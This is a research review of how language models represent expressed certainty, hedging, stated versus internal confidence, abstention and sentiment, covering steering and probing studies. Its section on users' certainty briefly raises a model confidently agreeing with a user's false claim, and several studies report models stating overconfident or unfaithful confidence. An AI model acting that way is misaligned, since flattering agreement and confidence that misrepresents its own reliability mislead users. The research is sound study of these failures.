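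Steering doesn't show whether a vector represents how certain the model sounds or how unfamiliar the subject is. Models hedge about unfamiliar subjects, so adding a vector for unfamiliarity would also make them hedge. Transfer between TriviaQA and PopQA doesn't settle this either, because their obscure questions are obscure in much the same way. It is better to compare activations within one question, as *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) does to control for difficulty and topic.

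### Fewer confident errors, more refusals

Ji and colleagues used the vector to reduce hallucinations, meaning wrong answers that a model gives instead of declining. They compared verbal uncertainty with semantic uncertainty, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. To calculate it, they sampled ten answers to a question, grouped them by meaning, and took the entropy of the groups. The result is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10, if all ten differ. Llama's answers reached this maximum when it was asked for the famous piece in an opera about Tsar Sultan, and only one of the ten was the correct "Flight of the Bumblebee".

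A model that keeps changing its answer but always sounds sure is probably hallucinating. A logistic regression that used both semantic uncertainty (how much the answers vary in meaning) and verbal uncertainty (how unsure they sound) predicted hallucinations better than semantic uncertainty alone for every model and question set. For Llama, AUROC rose from 71.2% to 75.7% on PopQA but only from 79.2% to 79.7% on TriviaQA. Part of the gain comes from refusals, which are labeled "not a hallucination" and also receive the highest verbal uncertainty. Verbal uncertainty can therefore improve the prediction just by identifying refusals, which are common on PopQA.

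When the detector flagged an answer, they steered the model towards uncertainty. The steering strength was the gap between the answer's semantic and verbal uncertainty, both on a scale from 0 to 1, up to a maximum set for each model. Across four models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama, confident wrong answers fell by an average of about 30%. The correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty also rose, from 0.34 to 0.55 for the smaller Llama.

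The fuller results show where those wrong answers went. Each figure is an average over the three question sets, before and after steering.

| Model | Wrong and confident | Wrong but hedged | Refused | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 0% → 3.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 48.5% → 46.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 0% → 6.3% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 45.3% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 0% → 8.5% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% |
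| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 0% → 3.5% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 64.1% → 62.9% |

For the smaller Llama, confident wrong answers fell by 10.1 percentage points, but hedged wrong answers rose by only 3.4, so two-thirds of the improvement came from refusals. The split was similar for Mistral, while for Qwen most of the improvement came from hedging. A refusal removes the content along with the commitment, though it may well be more useful than a confident error.

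Single answers show the same thing. When asked which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East, Llama correctly named the Harlem River. With α at 0.14 or 0.70, it expressed uncertainty but still named the Harlem River, though at 0.14 it added that some people consider it a strait. At 1.4, it responded that it could not verify the name. In another case, Llama had consistently named the right winner of the 2013 Grand National, but its sampled answers disagreed about details such as the jockey, so their semantic entropy was high, and steering turned a correct answer into a refusal.

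The rate of correct answers fell by only about one or two points, but this is weak evidence that steering preserved content, because the method mostly leaves correct answers alone. The rate also wouldn't change if steering replaced one wrong answer with another.

Random vectors of the same size also reduced Llama's confident wrong answers, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the model in any direction. On TriviaQA, they cut the rate from 23.3% to 20.1%, and the real direction cut it to 19.0%, so most of the benefit there did not depend on which direction was used. On NQ-Open, random vectors cut the rate from 40.2% to 35.2%, but the real direction cut it to 26.2%, so the direction clearly has an effect of its own.

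### Certainty as the default

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, used much closer comparisons. They gave the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B the controlled stories about boxes and hidden objects that Li and colleagues wrote to test "may" and "has to". In one pair, a stamp is in a yellow, white or black case, and the question is whether it is in the yellow one. The first version rules out white and black, so the model should answer that the stamp is there. The second leaves out one premise, so only black is ruled out and the model should answer that the stamp might be there.

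Qwen3-4B answered with certainty in all 150 stories that justified it. In the 300 that didn't, 14% of the answers that counted were wrongly certain. When the model was instructed to say "I don't know" if it couldn't determine the answer, it wrongly committed to an answer in 27% of cases. When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it gave a 5 in 80% of cases.

Mazzaccara and colleagues looked for what controls how certain the model sounds by using transcoders, which are extra networks that imitate a layer of the model with only a few units active at a time. These units, called features, often each respond to a recognisable concept. They searched the middle layers for features that were more active in one version of the stories and also made the next word more likely to be "might" or "could", or else "is" or "did".

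The word "is" depended on a broad set of features active in both the certain and uncertain stories, and features specific to the certain stories contributed almost nothing to it. Most of the support for "might" came from a small group of features specific to the uncertain stories. Mazzaccara and colleagues describe certainty as the model's default and uncertainty as a sparse override. In the stories where the model was wrongly certain, fewer than half of the uncertainty features were active, and those were at about two-thirds of their usual strength.

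They tested this by changing the top 20 uncertainty features:

- Boosting them to 1.5 times their strength fixed 23 of 34 wrongly certain answers, and boosting them to 2.5 times fixed 32.
- Suppressing them completely cut correct hedging from 99% to 0%, with intermediate results at intermediate strengths.
- Suppressing the top 20 certainty features had no effect, and the model remained correct in 100% of the certain stories.
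- Suppressing random features also had no effect.

The first two results follow partly from how the features were chosen, since each had to push towards "might", so the tests on other ways of expressing uncertainty are more informative. Tripling the same 20 features turned 30 of 82 wrongly committed answers into "I don't know". It also fixed about a quarter of the errors in an Italian translation of the stories and just under a fifth in a Chinese one. The features do more than produce English modal verbs, but they work much better on "might" than on anything else.

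Numeric scores hardly changed. Tripling the features brought only 1 of 241 overconfident scores below 5. The model gave the score 5 an average probability of 0.95 in these cases, so a modest intervention was unlikely to change the output.

The stories match content much better than the trivia questions do, because both versions ask about the same stamp in the same case. The evidence still has to differ for one answer to be certain and the other not. The features might therefore represent that the evidence leaves the question open, which might then lead the model to hedge. If suppressing the features makes the model say "is", it could have lost either the hedge or the information that the white case is still possible. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking the model to hedge an answer that the story settles, or to guess boldly when the story leaves the answer open.

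The effect on content is also only partly clear. Replacing "might be" with "is" could leave the claim about the yellow case intact, but an answer that begins with "is" could also continue "not in the yellow case". Outside the stories, the same intervention had mixed effects. When Mazzaccara and colleagues asked whether someone could start a fire with kindling, boosting the features changed "can start a fire" to "could start a fire", which keeps the content. When they asked about eating soup with a bucket, it replaced "Yes, someone could technically" with a remark that the question was playful or hypothetical, so the model no longer answered the question.

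### Is there a single direction?

Mazzaccara and colleagues regard their results as support for the linear dimension that Ji and colleagues found. The two are compatible, but the second study suggests that only the uncertain end of that dimension corresponds to active features. On that view, the model sounds confident when its uncertainty features are inactive. Adding an uncertainty vector activates them, while subtracting it helps only if there is some uncertainty left to remove.

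A difference in means also can't show that a model has only one mechanism for hedging, because it produces one vector however many mechanisms there are. For example, a model's activation might be (5, 5) for every confident answer, (7, 5) when a missing premise makes it hedge, and (5, 7) when an unfamiliar subject does. If half the hedged answers have each cause, their average is (6, 6) and the difference from confident answers is (1, 1). Steering by adding (1, 1) to an activation raises both numbers and makes the model hedge, even though the model has two separate mechanisms and neither lies along (1, 1).

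In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) looked for four kinds of uncertainty: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each kind, they chose words that express it and words that express the corresponding certainty. They calculated which activations would make the model more likely to produce each set of words, then subtracted the certainty activations from the uncertainty ones. Adding any of the four resulting directions to Qwen3.5's activations could make the model hesitate, even on simple questions.

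That is evidence against a single direction, but it is weaker than it may appear, because Braun and colleagues used a mathematical step to put the four directions at right angles, and the steering results are examples rather than success rates. A preliminary test provides better evidence. It compared activations on pairs of prompts designed to produce each kind of uncertainty without naming it. The differences corresponded to different vocabulary: "ambiguous" for ambiguity, "controversial" for conflicting evidence, and "cannot" and "unable" for missing information. Models may therefore represent the reason for their uncertainty, in which case a vector from trivia questions would mostly capture one reason, a gap in knowledge.

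Confidence stated as a number may depend on different components from confidence expressed in words. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had two models with 3 billion parameters answer a question and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They looked for components that favoured high ratings over low ones. Steering ten of these components during the rating step cut one model's calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, from 0.492 to 0.111 on PopQA. Lowering every score on a difficult set of questions can produce a similar cut, so the result doesn't show that the model became better at recognising its mistakes.

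Zhao and colleagues' study shows that steering can move numeric confidence a long way, in contrast to the 1 in 241 in Qwen3-4B. This is probably because they selected components for their effect on numbers, while the Qwen3-4B features were selected for their effect on "might" and "could". The models, scales and questions also differ, so the contrast does not prove that numeric and verbal confidence have separate controls. The two-step design keeps content fixed because steering begins after the model has answered. Steering therefore changes a second statement about the answer, not the commitment expressed in the answer itself.

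Assertiveness might also have separate components. In *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, Tsujimura and Tagade (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to predict human ratings of assertiveness for 645 texts, including online comments and persuasive arguments. The boundary that best separated low from high assertiveness in the model's activations put only 25 texts on the high side. On a two-dimensional map of the activations, these 25 fell into two clusters, which the researchers labelled "emotional" and "logical" with the help of ChatGPT summaries.

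When Tsujimura and Tagade removed the vector for the emotional cluster, predictions got worse for many texts. Removing the logical vector mainly affected the logical texts. They conclude that assertiveness has two orthogonal components, but 25 texts are very few to support this conclusion. The clusters could also be kinds of argument rather than kinds of commitment, because an argument full of statistics and an emotional appeal differ in content, however firmly each speaker stands behind it. The model only scored other people's writing, so the experiment cannot show whether these vectors affect how certain the model's own answers sound, or whether changing the vectors would leave the content of those answers the same.

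### How a user's certainty carries over

The way a user talks can also affect how certain the model sounds. In a small experiment, Llama 2 13B Chat responded to prompts in which the user was either certain or uncertain about a fact. The model answered in a declarative style 97.5% of the time when the user was certain, but answered tentatively only 57.5% of the time when the user was uncertain. The rest of its answers to uncertain users were confident.

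This fits the idea that certainty is the default. Without a neutral user for comparison, the 97.5% could be how often this model sounds confident anyway, rather than evidence that it mirrors its users almost perfectly. Only the 57.5% clearly suggests that the user's tone had an effect.

The experiment then used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to find which ones transfer a behaviour. Copying activations from the run with the certain user restored a confident style (score 1.0), and copying in the other direction produced a tentative style (score 0.9). The same group of layers produced both effects. A control comparing formal and informal users pointed to the same half of the network, although formality's effect was concentrated in the last three layers.

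One interpretation is that certainty and uncertainty compete within a shared circuit, with certainty usually winning. Patching whole layers is too coarse to establish that. Late layers largely determine the next word, so copying them is likely to transfer almost any property of the wording, as the formality result suggests. The scores also measure only style. If a user confidently states something false and the model replies confidently, the model may be agreeing with the user, in which case the content has changed too.

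Other aspects of a conversation also affect how certain a model sounds. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), short cues that conveyed criticism, approval or irrelevance raised models' reported confidence and weakened its correlation with their internal probabilities, although none of the cues gave the models a better reason to be confident. The survey *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) likewise concludes that the context and subject of a conversation heavily bias the uncertainty models express. An experiment on expressed certainty therefore needs to keep the user's tone fixed or vary it deliberately.

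### Side effects on the answer

Steering towards uncertainty can change what a model claims about the question. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026), researchers asked a model when the current Dalai Lama was born and told it to mention any ambiguity in the question. Without steering, it answered that there was none. After the researchers added a vector for ambiguity, it answered that the phrasing could be slightly ambiguous because different people have held the title, even though the question specified the current one. The steered answer sounds less certain because it makes a new and rather doubtful claim.

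Some of the vagueness seen after certainty steering may occur whatever the vector targets. Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, steered three models towards or away from behaviours such as seeking wealth or preferring immediate rewards. A judge model compared the steered and unsteered text on 15 properties, including formality, depth of reasoning and use of evidence. The property changed significantly in 424 of 495 tests (86%). Steered text was generally more ambiguous and more contradictory, although none of the vectors targeted certainty. So if certainty steering makes text vaguer, that is weak evidence about the vector unless unrelated vectors of similar strength increase vagueness less.

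When steering changed a property unintentionally, Adarsh and colleagues added a second vector for that property. This undid about 78% of the changes they targeted and kept the intended behaviour in about 93% of cases. In principle, the same approach could protect the content of an answer during certainty steering, but they corrected stylistic properties such as formality, and no single vector represents "the same answer as before".

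Changing the wording without steering can also affect the answer, as Zhou and colleagues found with GPT-3. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026), adding a phrase that began "I'm 25% confident" to factual prompts lowered the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model by 15 percentage points. Some of the content changes under certainty steering may therefore come from the hedge itself, because the words that usually follow "I'm not certain, but" differ from those that follow a flat assertion.

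Research on grammar offers one way to measure how much steering changes content. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) describes steering verb tense and aspect, which sometimes changed the topic too. The researchers compared steered and unsteered text using BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning. The score averaged 0.56 when the model wrote a random sentence and 0.77 when it was asked to translate a sentence into another tense, so content was more stable when the task constrained it.

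BERTScore would be a crude check on hedging. Adding "Hmm, maybe" to "Bournemouth" would lower the score even though the answer is the same, while replacing Bournemouth with Brighton might barely change it. For short factual questions, researchers could instead extract the answer before and after steering and count four outcomes: the same answer with a hedge, the same answer without one, a different answer, and no answer. A vector that controls commitment alone should move answers between the first two and leave the other two counts unchanged.

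## Is sounding certain separate from the model's own estimate that it is right?

A model's stated confidence in an answer can be 95% even when it would get the answer right in only 40 of 100 attempts. The model may have no better estimate, or its activations may contain one while something else determines the number it states. In the second case, expressed certainty is separate from internal confidence, which is what Miao and Ungar (2026) argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*.

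### Three prompts and two probes

Miao and Ungar worked with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on the maths problems in MATH and three sets of general questions. They used three prompts:

- The correctness prompt asks the model to solve a problem and doesn't mention confidence.
- The confidence prompt asks the model to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it is that it can solve the problem, without solving it.
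- The joint prompt asks for the rating first and then the solution.

Miao and Ungar had each model attempt every question 50 times and recorded the share of correct answers. They trained a linear probe to predict that share from the activation at the end of the correctness prompt, before the model wrote anything. A second probe predicted the stated rating from activations under the confidence prompt. In the base version of Qwen, the accuracy probe reached an R² of 0.55 on test data and the confidence probe reached 0.85, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights was below 0.04 at every layer. They concluded that the model probably represents its chance of being correct separately from the confidence it states.

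The accuracy probe may be detecting the kind of maths problem rather than the model's own estimate that it is right. Some kinds are harder than others, so a probe could predict success by recognising the kind. Miao and Ungar report no comparison with a classifier that uses only the problem's wording.

They built a steering vector for stated confidence by comparing activations within each question. The model rated its confidence under 11 versions of the confidence prompt, ten of which had an added note. One note told the model to assume it was probably wrong, and another told it to trust its reasoning. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for ratings below 25 from the average for ratings above 75, then averaged these differences over all questions. This keeps the problem the same, unlike the trivia contrasts of Ji and colleagues. But an activation at the end of a prompt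 depends only on the prompt, so within a question every difference comes from the notes. The vector may therefore partly represent having received a cautious instruction.

Adding the vector while the model gave its rating changed the rating a great deal. At a strength of 0.75, the vector is three-quarters as long as an average activation.

| Model | Questions | Mean rating at −0.75 | Unsteered | Mean rating at +0.75 |
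|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 18.2 | 45.3 | 85.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 17.8 | 48.1 | 87.7 |
| Mistral 7B | MATH | 23.1 | 64.7 | 99.0 |
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 34.5 | 56.2 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 29.3 | 66.0 | 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 45.5 | 60.6 | 67.8 |

Reversing the sign of the vector reversed the effect, so general disturbance to the model is an unlikely explanation. A vector made from MATH alone also changed ratings on the other question sets, though in Qwen by only 10 to 12 points across the whole range. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, because Llama's unsteered average on TriviaQA is 48.1 in the main experiment and 24.2 in the transfer experiment.

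The model gave no answers here, so steering couldn't change any. But when Miao and Ungar steered under the joint prompt, the more they moved the rating, the less accurate the solutions became.

They also used the accuracy probe to choose a steering strength for each question, so that the model's stated confidence would match the probe's prediction. On MATH, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. These large gains don't show that the model can use the estimate on its own, because the researchers trained the probe on the model's measured accuracy and then steered the model to state the probe's output. Reporting that output directly should work about as well.

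### How much does a cosine near zero mean?

Each activation in Qwen2.5 7B has 3,584 numbers, so a cosine below 0.04 is roughly what unrelated vectors would give. The two probes' weights could also differ partly because the probes came from different prompts, one ending with a request for an answer and the other with the word "Confidence".

Even probes for the same property can be nearly orthogonal. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (Cohen, Fahn and de Melo, 2025) trained a separate probe on each of 16 question sets to predict whether a model's answer would be correct. In Llama 3.1 8B, nearly all the probes were close to orthogonal to one another. Most did little better than chance on other question sets, although in Qwen2.5 7B the probes trained on three sets of maths problems worked well on all three. Cohen and colleagues conclude that models have several kinds of uncertainty.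 Whether or not they are right, two accuracy probes can be as close to orthogonal as Miao and Ungar's accuracy and confidence probes, so the cosine alone cannot show that the model represents accuracy and stated confidence separately.

A probe finds one direction that works on its training data, and there may be others. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared right and wrong answers to the same questions in 11 models. The signal for correctness was strongest in a space of two to eight dimensions. Within that space, checking whether an activation was closer to the average for right or wrong answers worked about as well as a trained probe. Probes trained on one dataset transferred poorly to others, with AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66. Training on several datasets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.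 The single-dataset probes may therefore have missed a direction that the datasets share, though a joint probe could instead be combining signals that are each specific to one dataset.

Miao and Ungar also compared difference-in-means directions, which gave a different result from the probe weights. Under the confidence prompt, the direction from low to high accuracy and the direction from low to high stated confidence had a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. The two methods can give different results because a difference in means includes everything that differs between two groups, whereas a probe's weights depend on what each input adds to the prediction given the others.

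Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is 3 if the model is usually right about a question and 1 if it is usually wrong. The second is 3 if the model's stated confidence is high and 1 if it is low. Of eight questions, the model usually gets four right and four wrong. It states high confidence on three of the questions it usually gets right and one it usually gets wrong.

The questions the model usually gets right have an average activation of (3, 2.5) and the others (1, 1.5), so the accuracy direction is the difference, (2, 1). By the same calculation, the confidence direction is (1, 2). The two directions have a cosine of 0.8, although the model stores accuracy and confidence in separate numbers. A probe for accuracy needs only the first number and a probe for confidence only the second, so their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0.

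Now suppose the model states high confidence on only one question it usually gets right and on three it usually gets wrong. The directions become (2, −1) and (−1, 2), with a cosine of −0.8. The probe weights don't change, because the model still stores the two properties in the same places.

The same thing could explain Miao and Ungar's most striking result. Under the joint prompt, the cosine between the accuracy and confidence directions fell to −0.63. They call this the reasoning contamination effect, and suggest that a model mistakes its effort on a hard problem for engagement and so becomes more confident. But the reversal could also mean that, under the joint prompt, the model gave higher ratings to questions it was more likely to get wrong. If accuracy and confidence are stored in separate numbers in the activations and have equal variance, a correlation of −0.35 between them is enough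 to produce a cosine of −0.63. The activations also come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any of its solution, so the instruction to solve the problem could have affected them, but the reasoning itself could not have contaminated them directly.

*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that, in a model that writes out its reasoning, longer reasoning went with lower stated confidence (correlation −0.41, or −0.36 after controlling for question difficulty). The paper treats this as consistent with both reasoning contamination and the simpler explanation that hard questions need more tokens and get lower confidence ratings. The simpler explanation fits better, because in Miao and Ungar's account of reasoning contamination, effort raises confidence.

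Miao and Ungar's best evidence for separation is in an appendix, where they used matched activations to find ten directions each for confidence and accuracy. After they removed all ten accuracy directions, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its R². After they removed the ten confidence directions, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%. Removing a property's own ten directions reduced its R² to about zero, so the directions captured most of what a linear probe could use. This test is much more informative than a cosine because it shows whether one property remains predictable without the other's directions. But the accuracy signal was fairly weak in this analysis. Its directions explained only 17% to 28% of the variation in accuracy beyond what the confidence directions explained.

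### Confidence in an answer already given

The confidence prompt concerns a solution the model hasn't written yet, but a user who asks how sure a model is usually means an answer it has just given. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studies that case, mainly in Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The researchers showed the model a question and its own answer, then asked it to rate its confidence. Adding a confidence vector at the line break right after the answer raised or lowered the rating, but adding one at the next token or just before the answer had no effect. A model's activation at one token cannot depend on later text, so the activation at the line break contained no information about the later request for a rating. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates its answer automatically and retrieves the result when asked.

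Another experiment tested whether the activation at the line break represented confidence or just the content of the answer. Copying that activation from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating lowered the rating, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Copying between two questions with similar ratings did not produce such a shift. The answers were a few tokens long and contained no hedges, so the confidence vector could not have come from words such as "maybe".

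One measure of a model's internal confidence is token probability, or how likely the model was to write each word of its answer. Six measures based on token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's confidence ratings, whereas activations at the line break explained 38%. Stated confidence therefore depends on more than token probabilities.

Some of the rest may be a willingness to commit to the answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model was shown its answer again and chose whether to commit to it, which meant a fictitious user would see it, or to abstain. Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Confidence based on token probabilities had no such gap on average.

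A gap could arise trivially if models abstained whenever their rating fell below some threshold. To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could predict. In the four models that didn't reason before answering, the remainder still predicted the choice to abstain, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but was no better than chance at predicting correctness (0.49). Willingness to give a user an answer is close to speaker commitment, so this is some of the most direct evidence that commitment can vary separately from the likelihood of being right.

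In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activation just after the answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, and a second probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. The cosine between their weights was −0.01, which is as hard to interpret as Miao and Ungar's figure, although these two probes did use the same activations. The difference in AUROC is more informative. How difficult the questions look doesn't fully explain it, because a probe on the last token of the question predicted the choice with an AUROC of only 0.68.

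Stated confidence and token-probability confidence still overlap, more in some models than in others. Their difference-in-means vectors had a cosine of 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers of Gemma 4, and about 0.80 in Gemma 3, where Kumaran judged them too similar to steer separately. In Gemma 4, the part of the stated-confidence vector orthogonal to the token-probability vector still changed how often the model abstained. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also reports partial independence. Activations just before the answer predicted stated confidence with an R² of 0.39 and token-probability confidence with an R² of 0.58, and most of each prediction went beyond what the other measure could explain.

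### Do answers and confidence use the same parts of the network?

A model's estimate of its accuracy could still come from the same computation as its answer. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in eight models with a probe that predicts how often the model will answer a question correctly. They erased the name of the subject from questions such as "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?", then restored the original activations at one location at a time. Where this brought back the correct answer, it also tended to bring back the probe's original output. In most cases, recovery of one predicted recovery of the other with an R² above 0.6.

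Teplica and colleagues also switched off individual layers. The match was weaker, with a median R² of 0.33, but better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. They conclude that internal confidence and the answer largely share the same circuits, at least for recalling facts. Some overlap is expected, since a probe that depends on recognising the subject will fail when researchers erase the subject's name. The models never stated how confident they were, so the experiment did not test expressed certainty. Stated confidence could depend on something further, even if internal confidence comes from the same layers as the answer.

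*Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into individual features. Some features were associated only with uncertainty in the model's output, some only with wrong answers, and some with both. Suppressing the features associated only with uncertainty made the model much less accurate, so researchers can't assume that changing features that look specific to uncertainty would leave the content of its answers unchanged.

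### Recognising an unanswerable question and declining it

A model that declines to answer does not commit to any answer. In one small experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a probe distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% accuracy, but the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones. On average, the probe even scored the unanswerable questions that the model answered as slightly more unanswerable than those it declined. This mismatch gives some reason to treat a model's commitment to an answer as separate from its own estimate that the answer is right.

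The 97.4% exaggerates how well the model represents answerability. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) found that word counts alone reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the same question set, SelfAware, because its answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources. On real Reddit questions, some of which rest on a false assumption, word counts reached only 0.59, while trained probes reached 0.69 to 0.73 across five models. Classifiers based on the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers scored 0.50 to 0.58, and asking the models directly whether the premise was sound reached 0.67 at best. The activations therefore contained a modest signal that was mostly missing from the models' answers.

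*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes a similar gap in reasoning models, which often register that a problem has no solution but don't decline to answer it.

The signal can still affect behaviour. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025), adding a direction for unanswerable questions made the model abstain in 96% of cases. But the researchers chose that direction for its effect on abstaining, so it may represent declining to answer as much as the lack of an answer.

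Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, used matched questions to try to separate declining to answer from the reasons for declining. For example, "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous, but adding "2006" before "film" makes it clear. They found one direction for ambiguous questions, another for questions about invented things, and a third for harmful requests. Steering Qwen3-4B with any of these also affected how often it declined for the other reasons, which suggests that the three directions share a component for declining itself. Directions from matched questions were easier to interpret and had larger effects than directions from unrelated sets of questions.

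### How often do wrong answers carry a hedge?

Most users never ask for a confidence rating, so they have only the wording of an answer to judge by. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions. Each question also had a version missing a key detail. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

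The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were more likely to be wrong (64.0%) than unhedged ones (40.2%), but hedges were so rare that the wording separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56.

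When the key detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When they answered anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. They hedged 27.3% of these wrong answers, compared with 22.3% of the wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers asked for accurate and concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. They also couldn't measure the models' internal confidence because the service they used returned no token probabilities. The unhedged errors could therefore reflect either good estimates that the models didn't express or a lack of good estimates. Ji and colleagues measured both internal and expressed uncertainty in Llama 3.1 8B and found only a modest correlation between them.

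## Is sentiment represented apart from the event it is about?

Sentiment is the positive or negative attitude that a text expresses. Like commitment, it can vary while the propositional content stays the same. For example, "Happily, the gate is closed" and "Sadly, the gate is closed" report the same fact with opposite attitudes. But sentiment and commitment are different properties, since people often lament things they are certain of.

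Someone who replies "That's not true" to "Unfortunately, the gate is closed" is denying that the gate is closed, not that this is unfortunate. Mayol and Castroviejo (2026), in *(Non)Integrated Evaluative Adverbs in Questions*, note that nobody can directly deny what such adverbs add, and that the adverbs don't change the sentence's truth conditions. *Unfortunate questions*, a paper on French, follows an analysis of "malheureusement" ("unfortunately") as an ancillary commitment. On that view, the speaker asserts that the gate is closed and also takes on a secondary commitment to this being unfortunate, so a lament carries more commitment than a flat assertion.

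If models represented attitudes separately from events, it would be more plausible that they also represent commitment separately from content. But most sentiment experiments change the event along with the sentiment. "The guests sat down at once" and "The guests waited an hour" differ in sentiment because they report different facts, so a difference between their activations could reflect the facts, the attitude or both.

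### The sentiment direction

The best-known early evidence comes from *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023). The researchers filled a film review template with positive words such as "incredible" or negative ones such as "horrible", then used five methods to find a direction in GPT-2's activations that separated the two. The five directions were similar, with cosines of 0.73 to 0.99. Activations along this direction also depended on context. In "Don't doubt it", the activation at "doubt" changed from negative to positive after a few layers.

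To test whether a model uses this direction, they took real film reviews that the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia classified correctly, then removed the direction from the model's activations at every token and layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. Removing the sentiment direction at commas alone lowered accuracy by 18 points, or 36% of the accuracy above chance, although a comma has no sentiment of its own.

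Names can store sentiment as well. Another test gave Pythia a story in which John hates parties and Mark loves them, followed by an unfinished sentence about how John feels about a gala. Some of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, read mainly from the comma after John's preference and wrote to the second mention of his name. Tigges and colleagues replaced the information at the two commas with information from a story in which John loves parties and Mark hates them. This reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 37%, about as much as replacing the information at the words before the commas (38%).

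Sentiment can therefore persist in the activations after the words that expressed it. This doesn't show that it is represented apart from the event, because the activations at the comma may also encode what John hates. The reviews don't show this either, because calling a film horrible makes a different claim from calling it incredible. In the story about John, the attitude is part of the content, since the narrator asserts that John hates parties but expresses no feeling about them.

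Tigges and colleagues themselves wondered whether they had found a universal sentiment direction or only the largest component shared by several more specific ones.

### One event in eight styles

In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single direction is enough to represent sentiment. They had GPT-4o write 221 everyday events, each with a good and a bad outcome, and describe each outcome in eight styles, made up of four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and four audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers). They ran the resulting 3,536 texts (221 events × 2 outcomes × 8 styles) through Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B.

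For each event and style, they subtracted one activation from the other:

sentiment difference = activation for the positive text − activation for the negative text

The subtraction cancels whatever the two texts have in common, such as a restaurant and a change to Monday's reservations. The shared sentiment direction is the sum of the differences for 155 training events, scaled to a length of 1. Each difference was then split into a part along this direction and a residual at right angles to it.

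On 33 new events, the average difference pointed almost the same way as the shared direction, with cosines of 0.953 to 0.975. But in a typical single case, the shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the difference's squared length.

Both can be true because averaging cancels whatever varies from case to case. Suppose the sentiment difference is (1, 2) for a text about a gate and (1, −2) for one about soup. The average is (1, 0), so the shared direction lies along the first coordinate and has a cosine of 1 with the average. The gate difference has a squared length of 1² + 2² = 5, of which 1, or 20%, lies along the shared direction, so the cosine between them is √0.2, or about 0.45. The residual, (0, 2), has 89% of the original length, compared with 83% to 91% in the real models.

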